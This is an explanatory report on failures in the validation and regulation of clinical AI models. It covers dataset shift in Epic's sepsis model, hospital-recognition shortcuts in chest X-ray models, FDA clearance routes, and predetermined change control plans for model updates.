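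Changes in record-keeping can cause a shift too. Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) could not get Epic's model for *AI Gone Astray*, so they built their own models from the same types of input. They trained them on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 at one Boston hospital and tested them on later years. The AUC of their neural network fell from 0.73 to 0.53 by 2017–2019. Much of this drop came from the hospital's switch to a new set of diagnosis codes in October 2015. Without the codes, the network's AUC fell only to 0.67. The AUC of a logistic regression, the type of model Epic used, fell less, from 0.71 to 0.63, and removing the codes hardly helped.

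Yang and colleagues also trained and tested the network on random samples from all years combined, as developers commonly do. It then scored 0.79, and the decline did not appear.

The evidence doesn't show exactly how much of the gap comes from the definition, the weak model or the change in patients. A useful check, which only Epic could easily run, would be to apply the Michigan definition to Epic's own development data. If the AUC fell to about 0.63 there too, the change in patients would explain little of the gap.

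### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The model combines many decision trees, and each health system can train it on its own patients.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. They set the threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

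| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new model beat the original at every site. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites under the same definition, which confirms that the choice of hospital matters. Local training did not remove the differences between sites. MetroHealth's threshold of 35 could give very different results at Michigan, where the model needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share of cases.

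The study left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score for them. At Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model can reliably score a smaller share of sepsis cases there than the table suggests.

Dutta and colleagues ran the revised model silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in 2024. The AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, and 0.85 and 0.94 for two other official definitions. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of cases, but only 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The team found no drift, but they monitored the model for less than six months.

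Better predictions do not necessarily save lives. Cull and colleagues reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after they introduced alerts from the original model. But they identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are more aware of sepsis may record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if just as many patients died.

Hospitals have also been slow to switch to the revised model. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, using it and more than 100 still using the original.

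### How the model avoided FDA review

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some software for supporting clinical decisions from the legal definition of a device. The software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from diagnostic tests on samples, or patterns from equipment that acquires signals (Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026)).
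2. It works with medical information, such as patient data and trusted clinical references.
3. It supports a health professional's decision rather than driving it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software (Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026)).

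When Epic released its model in 2018, a vendor could reasonably argue that a sepsis score met these conditions. The score came from data in the health record, and a clinician decided how to respond. The fourth condition was the hardest to meet, because a busy nurse who sees a high score may have little time to work out why it is high.

The FDA took a stricter view in its 2022 final guidance, which treated software that gives a risk score or a probability of a condition as a device. However, guidance is not binding, and MedTech Dive reported that in 2024 hospitals were still using sepsis tools the FDA had not reviewed. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions not in the statute.

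The FDA replaced that guidance in January 2026 without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The new version includes enforcement discretion for certain prediction software, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*. Under enforcement discretion, the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for a product, even if it is legally a device.

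The FDA still reviewed sepsis software after the revision. In May 2026, Bayesian Health announced that its continuous AI sepsis monitor had received 510(k) clearance, and said it was the first of its kind to do so (Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*). If that is right, Epic's model, which also scores patients continuously, had gone eight years without clearance.

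Epic would have found it harder to avoid review in the European Union. The EU definition of a medical device includes software for prediction and has no exemption for advice that a clinician can check. Under Rule 11, a sepsis score would be in class IIa or higher, so a notified body would have to assess the maker. A class above IIa is quite likely because a missed case of sepsis can be fatal, though the maker might argue that the score only prompts a clinician to look again.

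### A sepsis tool the FDA did authorise

In April 2024 the FDA (2024) granted a De Novo request for Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, the first AI sepsis tool it had authorised. The tool does a narrower job than Epic's, as a doctor orders it once, like a blood test, for a patient with suspected sepsis. It uses up to 22 measurements to give the patient a score and one of four risk categories.

Prenosis trained the model on 2,366 patients and validated it on 746, with three physicians deciding who had sepsis. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, gives an AUC of 0.81, above the goal of 0.75. This is not directly comparable with the 0.63 for Epic's model, because Epic's model scored all adult patients.

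The validation was a limited test of how well the tool would work in new hospitals. None of the three validation hospitals had supplied training data, but two had supplied patients for tuning the model. The smallest of the three contributed 73 patients, of whom about 16 would have had sepsis if its sepsis rate matched the overall rate. With so few cases, the margin of error on that hospital's AUC would be about ±0.14, which could easily hide a difference as large as the one between Michigan and MetroHealth.

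The FDA also set binding special controls for this type of device. Makers must test on representative patients, justify their definition of sepsis on clinical grounds, and report results by study site and subgroup. After sale, they must follow a plan to monitor performance, look for the causes of any change, and tell users how the device currently performs. The order lists failure to generalise to the intended patients as a risk to health.

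### What clearance would have caught

These controls would probably have stopped the 2018 version of Epic's model, since billing codes are hard to justify as a definition of sepsis. But the FDA wrote them three years after the Michigan study exposed the problem. A reviewer in 2018 might have accepted Epic's definition and its AUC of up to 0.83.

No validation study from before 2020 could have measured the effect of COVID-19. Clearance under the 2024 controls would require more than a single measurement, but the order requires only "regular assessment", without setting an interval or a level of performance at which the maker must act. Michigan's nurses noticed the surge within four weeks, probably sooner than the maker would have with quarterly checks.

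Monitoring by the maker would be more useful for missed cases, which staff cannot spot from the alerts. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) proposes repeated checks at each hospital and a new assessment when the patient population changes, and argues that this might have reduced the problems with Epic's model. Nobody has tested that on the model, but the differences between the four health systems in 2026 make a strong case for local checks. The FDA's controls would also entitle organisations still using the original model to hear from its maker how well it now performs.

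## Chest X-ray models that learned the hospital, and what FDA clearance asks for

Software that reads X-rays cannot avoid FDA review the way Epic's sepsis model did, because the 2016 exemption for clinical decision support does not cover software that processes medical images. Most makers of such software need 510(k) clearance. But a model can pass a seemingly sound test by recognising which hospital took an image, so the kind of test the FDA asks for matters.

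### A pneumonia model at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. The 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient care network in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and set aside a fifth of the patients at each hospital for testing. They used the Indiana images only as an outside test. The table gives the AUC for each model.

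| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The models trained at one hospital did worse at the other. They did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained, but only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the study could easily have missed a real drop in performance.

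The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the models trained at each hospital alone (0.802 and 0.750). Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, so a model that could tell the hospitals apart had a big advantage on the pooled test.

A hospital that bought the model could get many more false alarms than the pooled test suggested. When the researchers set the threshold to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, the model wrongly flagged 29% of the images without pneumonia in the pooled test and 77% of those in Indiana.

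### How recognising the hospital raises the score

Suppose a developer pools 1,000 images from hospital A, where 30% of patients have a disease, with 1,000 from hospital B, where 2% do. The model cannot detect the disease, but it can identify the hospital, so it gives every image from A a score of 1 and every image from B a score of 0.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 300 | 20 | 320 |
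| Healthy | 700 | 980 | 1,680 |

The AUC compares random pairs of one diseased and one healthy image, and counts a tie as half. The diseased image comes from A with probability 300/320 = 0.938, and the healthy one comes from B with probability 980/1,680 = 0.583. So the model ranks the pair correctly with probability 0.938 × 0.583 = 0.547. Both images come from the same hospital, and therefore tie, with probability 0.427. This gives

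AUC = 0.547 + 0.427/2 = 0.76.

Within either hospital, every image has the same score and every pair ties, so the AUC is 0.50, the same as guessing.

For any model that gives only two scores, the calculation reduces to

AUC = 1/2 + (a − b)/2,

where a is the share of diseased images that get the higher score and b is the share of healthy images that do. Here a is 0.938 and b is 0.417. If the disease were equally common in both hospitals, a would equal b and the shortcut would be worth nothing.

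Testing the model on a random part of the developer's own data, as is usual, would not lower this score. A random fifth of the images would contain about 60 diseased and 140 healthy patients from A, and about 4 diseased and 196 healthy patients from B. The proportions are the same as before, so the AUC is still about 0.76. That figure is correct for new images from the same mixture of the two hospitals. But the model cannot pick out the sick patients within hospital B, which is what a doctor there needs it to do.

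Zech and colleagues ran this calculation on their real data. Ranking the pooled test images only by the pneumonia rate at each image's hospital, they got an AUC of 0.861.

### Which tests expose a shortcut

The developer's easiest test is to calculate the AUC separately for each hospital, which requires no new data. A model that has learned only to identify the hospital will score 0.50 at each one.

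But this test can miss shortcuts within a hospital. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

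Pneumonia was somewhat more common among the ward patients (41.1% against 32.8%), so information about the department could have helped the model slightly. By the formula above, a model that recognised only the department would score about 0.51 on these images. The gain could be much larger at a hospital that used one scanner for intensive care and another for outpatients.

Testing a model at a hospital that supplied no training data catches more shortcuts, because the scanners and routines there will often differ. But some shortcuts work almost everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a model may learn to look for the tube. Such a model could pass a test at a new hospital, where doctors also use tubes, and then miss untreated patients in the emergency department. To find this fault, the developer would have to test the model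 on patients who have a collapsed lung but no tube.

A model may perform worse at a new hospital even if it didn't use a shortcut, because the patients may be harder to diagnose or the labels may mean something different. At Mount Sinai, for instance, the labelling software counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used.

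To isolate the effect of the shortcut, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, with half of each set from NIH and half from Mount Sinai. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC, pooled test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
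| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the models did better on the pooled test and worse in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the models were using the hospital to predict pneumonia, because the researchers had kept the other conditions much the same. The size of the drop in Indiana is uncertain, since each score there has a margin of error of about ±0.09. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the pooled score was almost the same as the Indiana score. Developers can therefore balance their data so that this shortcut no longer improves the score, but they can do this only for patterns they know about, and they may have to discard many images.

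Editing the images is less promising because the clues to the hospital are spread across them. A developer could crop out the metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray, which the networks had learned to spot, but much of the remaining image would also identify the hospital. When the researchers divided images from NIH into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough for a network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

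### COVID-19 models and newer ones

The pandemic produced an extreme version of this problem. Developers had few X-rays of patients with COVID-19, so they could end up taking all their positive images from one collection and all their negative ones from another. In the formula above, a is then 1 and b is 0, so a model that recognises only the collection gets a perfect AUC of 1. Researchers call this worst-case confounding. Joseph Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that it lets a system learn to recognise data sets instead of real signs of disease.

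DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) tested whether models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on shortcuts rather than signs of disease, and concluded in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that they did. They built a model representative of those in dozens of published studies, then made small adjustments to produce hundreds more, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Performance dropped on new data sets, and the team then looked for the specific shortcuts. Testing so many variants made it less likely that one unlucky training run explained the result.

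These models probably did little harm to patients. DeGrave said in Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts* that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but possibly only for research. The pneumonia and COVID-19 experiments both used research models, so they show that ordinary development methods can produce this fault, but not how often FDA-cleared products have it.

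Later work suggests that COVID-19 models still generalised poorly even when all the data came from a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a model on X-rays from one set of patients. It scored an AUC of 0.76 on that set and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. The second set ran almost a year longer, to January 2022, so changes in the patients or the disease could explain some of the drop, and the model did not necessarily rely on a shortcut.

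Imaging foundation models, which developers pre-train on very large collections and then adapt to a task, could have the same problem. Zech and colleagues also started from a network pre-trained on a large database of everyday photographs, and it still learned to recognise the hospital. A foundation model may need fewer labelled X-rays, which would make it easier to balance the data. But if a developer adapts it on pooled images in which the hospital predicts the disease, recognising the hospital still improves its score. Developers would need to check for this in the same way, by reporting results for each hospital separately.

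### What the FDA's draft guidance recommends

The FDA described this failure in a draft guidance of 7 January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which sets out what makers should include when they apply to sell an AI device by any of the main routes. The agency warns that models can learn features of particular scanners or clinical sites that have little to do with a patient's condition, and gives the example of rulers in photographs of melanoma. It adds that such a fault is particularly hard to find when the test data contain the same misleading pattern as the training data.

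The draft recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data, and that the model's developers have no access to the test data. The agency considers a single site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. It also recommends that makers who rely on foreign data explain how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the United States.

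The FDA also wants makers to break down their results by subgroup, including age, sex, race, ethnicity, clinical site and equipment (such as the brand of camera). This breakdown is needed even when all the test sites are new. Suppose a model has learned to associate portable scanners with illness, and a maker tests it at three new hospitals. If the hospital with the sickest patients also uses the most portable scanners, the pooled result will still overstate the model's accuracy. Separate results for each site and type of scanner would show the problem.

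Small subgroups limit what this can reveal. Unless a maker makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers" of patients in it and doesn't require enough for a statistically reliable result. In the example, the 1,000 images from hospital B include 20 diseased patients, so the AUC has a margin of error of about ±0.13. That sample would be enough to expose a model that can only identify the hospital, but it would not reliably distinguish an AUC of 0.73 from one of 0.81, roughly the difference between NIH and Mount Sinai for the model trained on both.

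For software that assists a radiologist, the main evidence is typically a reader study, which compares how doctors perform with and without the software. This tests the product as people will use it, and a good radiologist may overrule a bad suggestion. But if the study uses images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, the shortcut will make the software look more helpful than it would be elsewhere.

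The draft would be less likely to catch the chest tube shortcut. It tells makers to consider disease variables and other relevant confounding factors when they choose subgroups, which could include whether a patient has already been treated. But the maker or the FDA's reviewer would have to think of that factor.

### Whether clearance requires the test

A maker can lawfully get clearance without following any of these recommendations. The document is a draft, marked as not for implementation, and even the final version will not be binding.

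Most makers only have to show substantial equivalence to a predicate, which does not have to contain AI. The FDA says it can find an AI device equivalent to one without AI if, among other conditions, both have the same intended use and the AI does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Whether a model has learned the hospital is arguably a different question, since an older device with no trained model could not have this fault. A reviewer who took that view could ask for results from new hospitals, and the FDA reserves the right to request more information during any review. So a maker may well have to provide those results, depending on the reviewer and the device.

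The FDA can also make such tests binding through special controls, though this is slower because it has to write the controls for each type of device. In 2024, it used them to require makers of sepsis tools to report results by study site.

A shortcut that gets through review could go undetected for a long time. The FDA says it generally does not require a 510(k) submission to include a plan for monitoring performance, unless a special control requires one. Makers must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but someone first has to connect these to the model.

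The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final guidance on the lower-priority B-list, for documents the agency will publish if resources permit. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA moved it to its top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

Two major device trade associations argued that the draft partly repeats existing guidance (McCarty, 2025, *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*). They have a point, because the draft refers makers to many older documents, including guidance on testing software that detects abnormalities in radiology images. But having the advice on sites, scanners and independent test data in one place is useful, particularly for makers outside radiology.

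### What makers have disclosed

Public summaries of cleared devices rarely contain enough information to rule out a shortcut. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the FDA cleared up to 2023. The summaries gave study locations for only 127 of them (18%), patient demographics for 31 (4.5%) and some assessment of bias for 60 (8.7%).

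The devices with published locations had a median of four sites, so at least half would meet the FDA's suggestion of three if they were in different parts of the United States. But the number of sites does not show whether the same hospitals also supplied the training data. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. At a prevalence of 2%, a sample that size would include about six people with the disease, unless the maker had deliberately added more.

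Other reviews checked whether devices had any clinical testing at all. George Siontis and colleagues found that clinical performance studies were available for 505 of 903 AI devices (56%) when the FDA cleared them (reported in RAPS, 2025). *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* covers 61 devices that went through a conventional 510(k) review. Manufacturers reported a retrospective analysis, which uses existing patient records or images, for 72% of these devices and a formal prospective trial for 8%. For the remaining 20%, they reported no clinical testing and relied on the device's similarity to a predicate.

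Abulibdeh and colleagues applied a stricter standard, looking for registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of their 1,357 devices, but only three of the 34 with a linked trial. The total of 34 may be slightly too high, because their own breakdown lists four of the trials as retrospective.

The number of prospective trials is not the best measure of whether devices have been tested for shortcuts, though. A maker can find out whether its model relies on recognizing the hospital by running it on existing X-rays from hospitals outside its training data, as Zech and colleagues did, and would have little reason to register this as a trial. A prospective trial could also miss the problem if it took place only at the hospitals that supplied the training data. The low number of trials is more worrying when judging whether these devices improve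 patients' health.

If results for each hospital are missing from the public record, the maker may have given them to the FDA but left them out of the summary, which can exclude trade secrets and confidential commercial information. It may also have run the test and kept the results to itself, or never run the test. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed studies that makers carried out privately, and their data cannot show how much evidence the FDA saw.

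The orthopaedic devices are more informative on this point. If a summary gives similarity to a predicate as the basis for clearance and reports no clinical testing, the FDA probably did not require any. This suggests at least some AI devices have reached the market without a test that would expose a shortcut, though it does not mean those devices rely on shortcuts.

The draft guidance would help clarify this by recommending that public summaries describe the source and size of the development and test data, and explain how the maker kept the two independent. Until makers routinely publish this, a hospital that wants to know whether a product works on its own patients can ask the maker for results by site, or test the software on its own past X-rays before using it. If 2% of patients have the disease, the hospital would need X-rays from about 5,000 patients to include 100 with the disease,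 which would reduce the margin of error on the AUC to about ±0.06.

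## The FDA's pre-approved plans for model updates

FDA clearance applies to the version of a model that the maker submitted, but the maker can retrain the model and send the new version to every customer within days. Under the ordinary rules, the maker decides whether such a change needs another submission. Since December 2022, it has also been able to ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which describes future changes and how the maker will test them. A maker that follows its plan can release those changes without another submission.

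### The maker's judgement under the ordinary rules

The maker of a cleared device needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, which generally need a supplement to the approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. Makers record changes below these thresholds in their own files. Makers of approved devices must also report these changes to the FDA periodically, but makers of cleared devices, which include nearly all AI devices, do not have to.

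This rule works better for a new battery than for a retrained model. Retraining can alter every weight in a neural network and make it worse for a small group of patients while its average accuracy stays the same. A maker could decide in good faith that the change was not significant, and nobody outside the company would check.

The rule can also discourage useful updates, because a new submission takes time and money. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng and colleagues (2019) point out that reviewing each update separately gives up one of machine learning's main advantages, a model's ability to improve as data accumulate.

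### What the law allows

The FDA proposed these plans in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress gave them a legal basis by adding section 515C to the device statute. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, the FDA may clear a plan if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes and would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate, the existing device it is compared with, after them. The first condition prevents a maker from getting an unsafe or ineffective model cleared by promising to improve it later.

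The FDA gives the details in guidance, mainly *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The guidance is not binding, but a plan has legal force once the FDA has authorised it. If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the maker expects afterwards. The FDA recommends including only a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states how often it expects to update, whether software or people will carry out the updates, and whether every customer will get the same version. The FDA is willing to consider models that update themselves, but suggests that makers limit how far they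 can change.

The second part, the modification protocol, sets out the method for each change:

- where new data will come from, and how the maker will keep test data away from its developers
- which parts of the model it will retrain, and what will trigger retraining
- which tests the new version must pass, and with what scores
- how it will release the update, inform users and monitor the results

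A version that fails its tests must stay off the market, but the maker may repeat a test if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

The third part is the impact assessment, in which the maker compares the device with and without each change and discusses the benefits and risks, including bias. The maker must also consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect, since individually harmless changes may cause harm together.

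### What a plan cannot change

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use and, in most cases, within its indications for use, which specify the condition and the patients the device is for.

The FDA illustrates this with an imaginary program that analyses skin lesions and was tested with one particular camera. The maker's plan allows it to add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, provided that the program performs as well with them as it did originally. The maker can therefore add two suitable phones without a new submission. It would need a new submission to use a thermal camera, which the plan does not mention, or to offer the program directly to patients, which would create risks that the plan does not address.

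The FDA's agreement covers the method as well as the change. In another of the agency's examples, a company that makes software for recommending ventilator settings makes a planned change but has to use a different reference standard, the method for deciding what the right answer was. The company needs a new submission even though the FDA had agreed to the change itself.

One example comes close to emergent behaviour. A maker retrains a model that detects when an intensive care patient becomes unstable, and finds that the new version can also predict instability. The maker cannot advertise this ability without a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In this example the maker noticed the new behaviour, but a plan gives no protection against behaviour that the maker's tests miss.

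### Labels and versions

The FDA recommends that manufacturers tell users on the label that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may change how it performs. After an update, the label should describe the change, the supporting data and the device's current performance. If the device must carry a unique device identifier, a new version or model needs a new one. Public summaries should describe the planned changes and the tests.

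If makers follow this advice, users will hear about each update. The FDA reviews the method in advance but does not check the result before release. The maker keeps the test results in its own records. If the maker later applies for some other change, it should summarise the updates it has already made, but the FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again.

Under the U.S. Code, only the version of a device that the FDA cleared or approved before any planned changes can serve as a predicate. A competitor therefore cannot base its own clearance on an updated version that the FDA has never examined. The updated version can become a predicate once it has been through a later 510(k).

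The final guidance of December 2024 settled several of these points. Al-Faruque (2024) reports in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* that the agency added a section on keeping track of versions. Each plan now has a title and a version number, which appear in the FDA's authorisation letter. The guidance also covers AI in general, whereas the 2023 draft covered only machine learning. Baumhardt (2025) writes in *Small Change* that the guidance otherwise stayed close to the draft.

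The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, removing references to the Biden administration's AI policy, according to The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025). The 2024 edition had taken its definition of AI from a Biden executive order and referred makers to the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* for patient characteristics to consider, such as disability and genetic information. The procedure itself appears intact. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) still calls for the same three parts, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same routes to authorisation.

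### How small losses add up

Makers usually cannot prove that a new version is exactly as good as the old one, so they use a non-inferiority test to show that it is not worse by more than a set margin. How well this test prevents performance from declining over many updates depends on which earlier version the maker compares each new one with.

Suppose a model starts with a sensitivity of 92%, and each update may lose up to 2 percentage points. Write s₀ for the original sensitivity, sₖ for the sensitivity after k updates and d for the margin. If the maker compares each version with the one before it, the rule is

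sₖ ≥ sₖ₋₁ − d, which allows sₖ to fall as low as s₀ − kd.

If it always compares with the original, the rule is

sₖ ≥ s₀ − d.

| Updates | Lowest sensitivity, compared with previous version | Missed per 1,000 patients with the disease | Lowest sensitivity, compared with original | Missed per 1,000 patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 80 | 92% | 80 |
| 1 | 90% | 100 | 90% | 100 |
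| 5 | 82% | 180 | 90% | 100 |
| 10 | 72% | 280 | 90% | 100 |

After ten updates, the model could miss more than three times as many patients as it did originally, even though every update passed its test. If every update is tested against a fixed reference, sensitivity cannot fall below 90%.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest version. That prevents the fall to 72%, but still allows later updates to undo earlier improvements. If one update raised sensitivity to 96%, the next three could lower it to 94%, 92% and 90%. A hospital that bought the device when its sensitivity was 96% would then have a version 6 points worse, and would know this only if it read the updated labels.

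Ten losses in a row are unlikely, because makers retrain models to improve them. But tests on limited numbers of patients can also give wrong results. If a maker proposes ten updates that should all fail, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Larger tests would help, but they are expensive. To show that sensitivity is above a floor p₀ when its true value is p₁, a maker needs roughly

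n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

patients with the disease. This gives a 5% chance of passing a model that is exactly at the floor and an 80% chance of passing the good one. For a true sensitivity of 92% and a floor of 90%, n is about 1,300. For a floor of 87% it is only about 240, so makers have a strong reason to prefer wide margins. A margin of 5 points, if each version only had to match the previous one, would allow sensitivity to fall from 92% to 42% in ten updates. Running both versions on the same patients usually reduces the number needed, because only the patients on whom the versions disagree help to tell them apart.

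### Simulations of approval policies

Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep". It can occur when they test each new drug against the last one and accept it even if it is slightly worse. Feng and colleagues simulated the same problem in medical software with automatic policies for approving updates. Some policies were simple and had no guarantee about how often they would approve a bad update. Others controlled the rate of bad approvals over the whole series of updates.

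Bio-creep occurred regularly under the simple policies. The two policies with error control limited it and still approved most of the useful updates. This suggests that makers would not have to give up much improvement to protect against bio-creep. The result comes from simulations, so it does not show how often cleared devices have declined in this way.

The guarantees also depend on the patient population staying the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that the earlier methods control errors only if all the data come from one distribution, and looks for approval policies that would work when the distribution shifts.

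A fixed minimum score can do harm when the patient population changes. Suppose patients become harder to diagnose, so that the current model catches 84% of cases and a retrained version catches 88%. If the plan requires 90%, hospitals have to keep the worse model until the FDA authorizes the update through a new submission. A plan that compares updates with the original model on the new patients avoids this, because the original model's score would fall too. It is therefore safer than a fixed score when the population is changing, though the maker should still have to report the drop in performance.

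The FDA asks makers how they will avoid learning too much about a test set they reuse. It does not recommend a method for controlling errors over a long series of updates, so a reviewer has to judge each plan separately.

### A plan in use

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, without an invasive procedure. The FDA authorised the software and a plan for updating it through the De Novo route. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update the maker later made under that plan.

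The plan used terminology from the 2019 discussion paper. "Pre-specifications" defined the permitted types of change, and an "algorithm change protocol" set out how to make and test them. The updated model had to meet the original's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity. No patient could appear in both the training data and the test data. The maker also had to show that the update was not inferior to the prior version in subgroups of patients.

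The fixed overall targets limit how far performance can fall over successive updates, but they allow a larger fall when the original device exceeded them by more. Prenosis's sepsis tool, for example, scored an AUC of 0.81 against a goal of 0.75. If its updates only had to meet that goal, they could lose most of the difference. Fibresolve's subgroup check limits how much a single update can lose relative to the prior version. For the first update, that version is the original. If each later update is compared only with the version before it, a subgroup's performance could decline further each time while the overall result stays above its target.

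Few AI devices have a plan so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. The FDA issued its final guidance on the plans only in December 2024, so the share may have risen since. Hospitals would often have trouble checking how an update affected a subgroup of patients, since only 26 of the 168 devices' public summaries gave any data on race or ethnicity.

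### Changes that plans do not cover

The FDA does not require makers to have a plan. The other 140 devices authorised in 2024 remain under the ordinary rules, and their makers decide which updates are significant. Some makers may never intend to retrain their models, while others may retrain them often and record each change as minor.

A plan also covers only changes that the maker can describe in advance. If a supplier replaces a foundation model that the product depends on, the maker can rely on its plan only if the plan specified that kind of change and a way to test it.

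The biggest gap is that a plan lets a maker update its model but doesn't require it to, so a model can stay the same while its surroundings change, as Epic's sepsis model did during COVID-19. A plan could have named such a shift as a trigger for retraining, which is one of the FDA's own examples. But the agency does not treat it as a deviation if a maker decides not to make a planned change.

Even a maker willing to update its model would have needed time to collect and label data from the new patients, whereas nurses at Michigan had the alerts paused within four weeks. In an emergency like that, the ability to switch a model off or return to an earlier version is more useful than the ability to retrain it. The FDA asks whether the maker has criteria for reversing an update, but an earlier version would not have helped with COVID-19, because it too would have learned from patients from before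 the pandemic.

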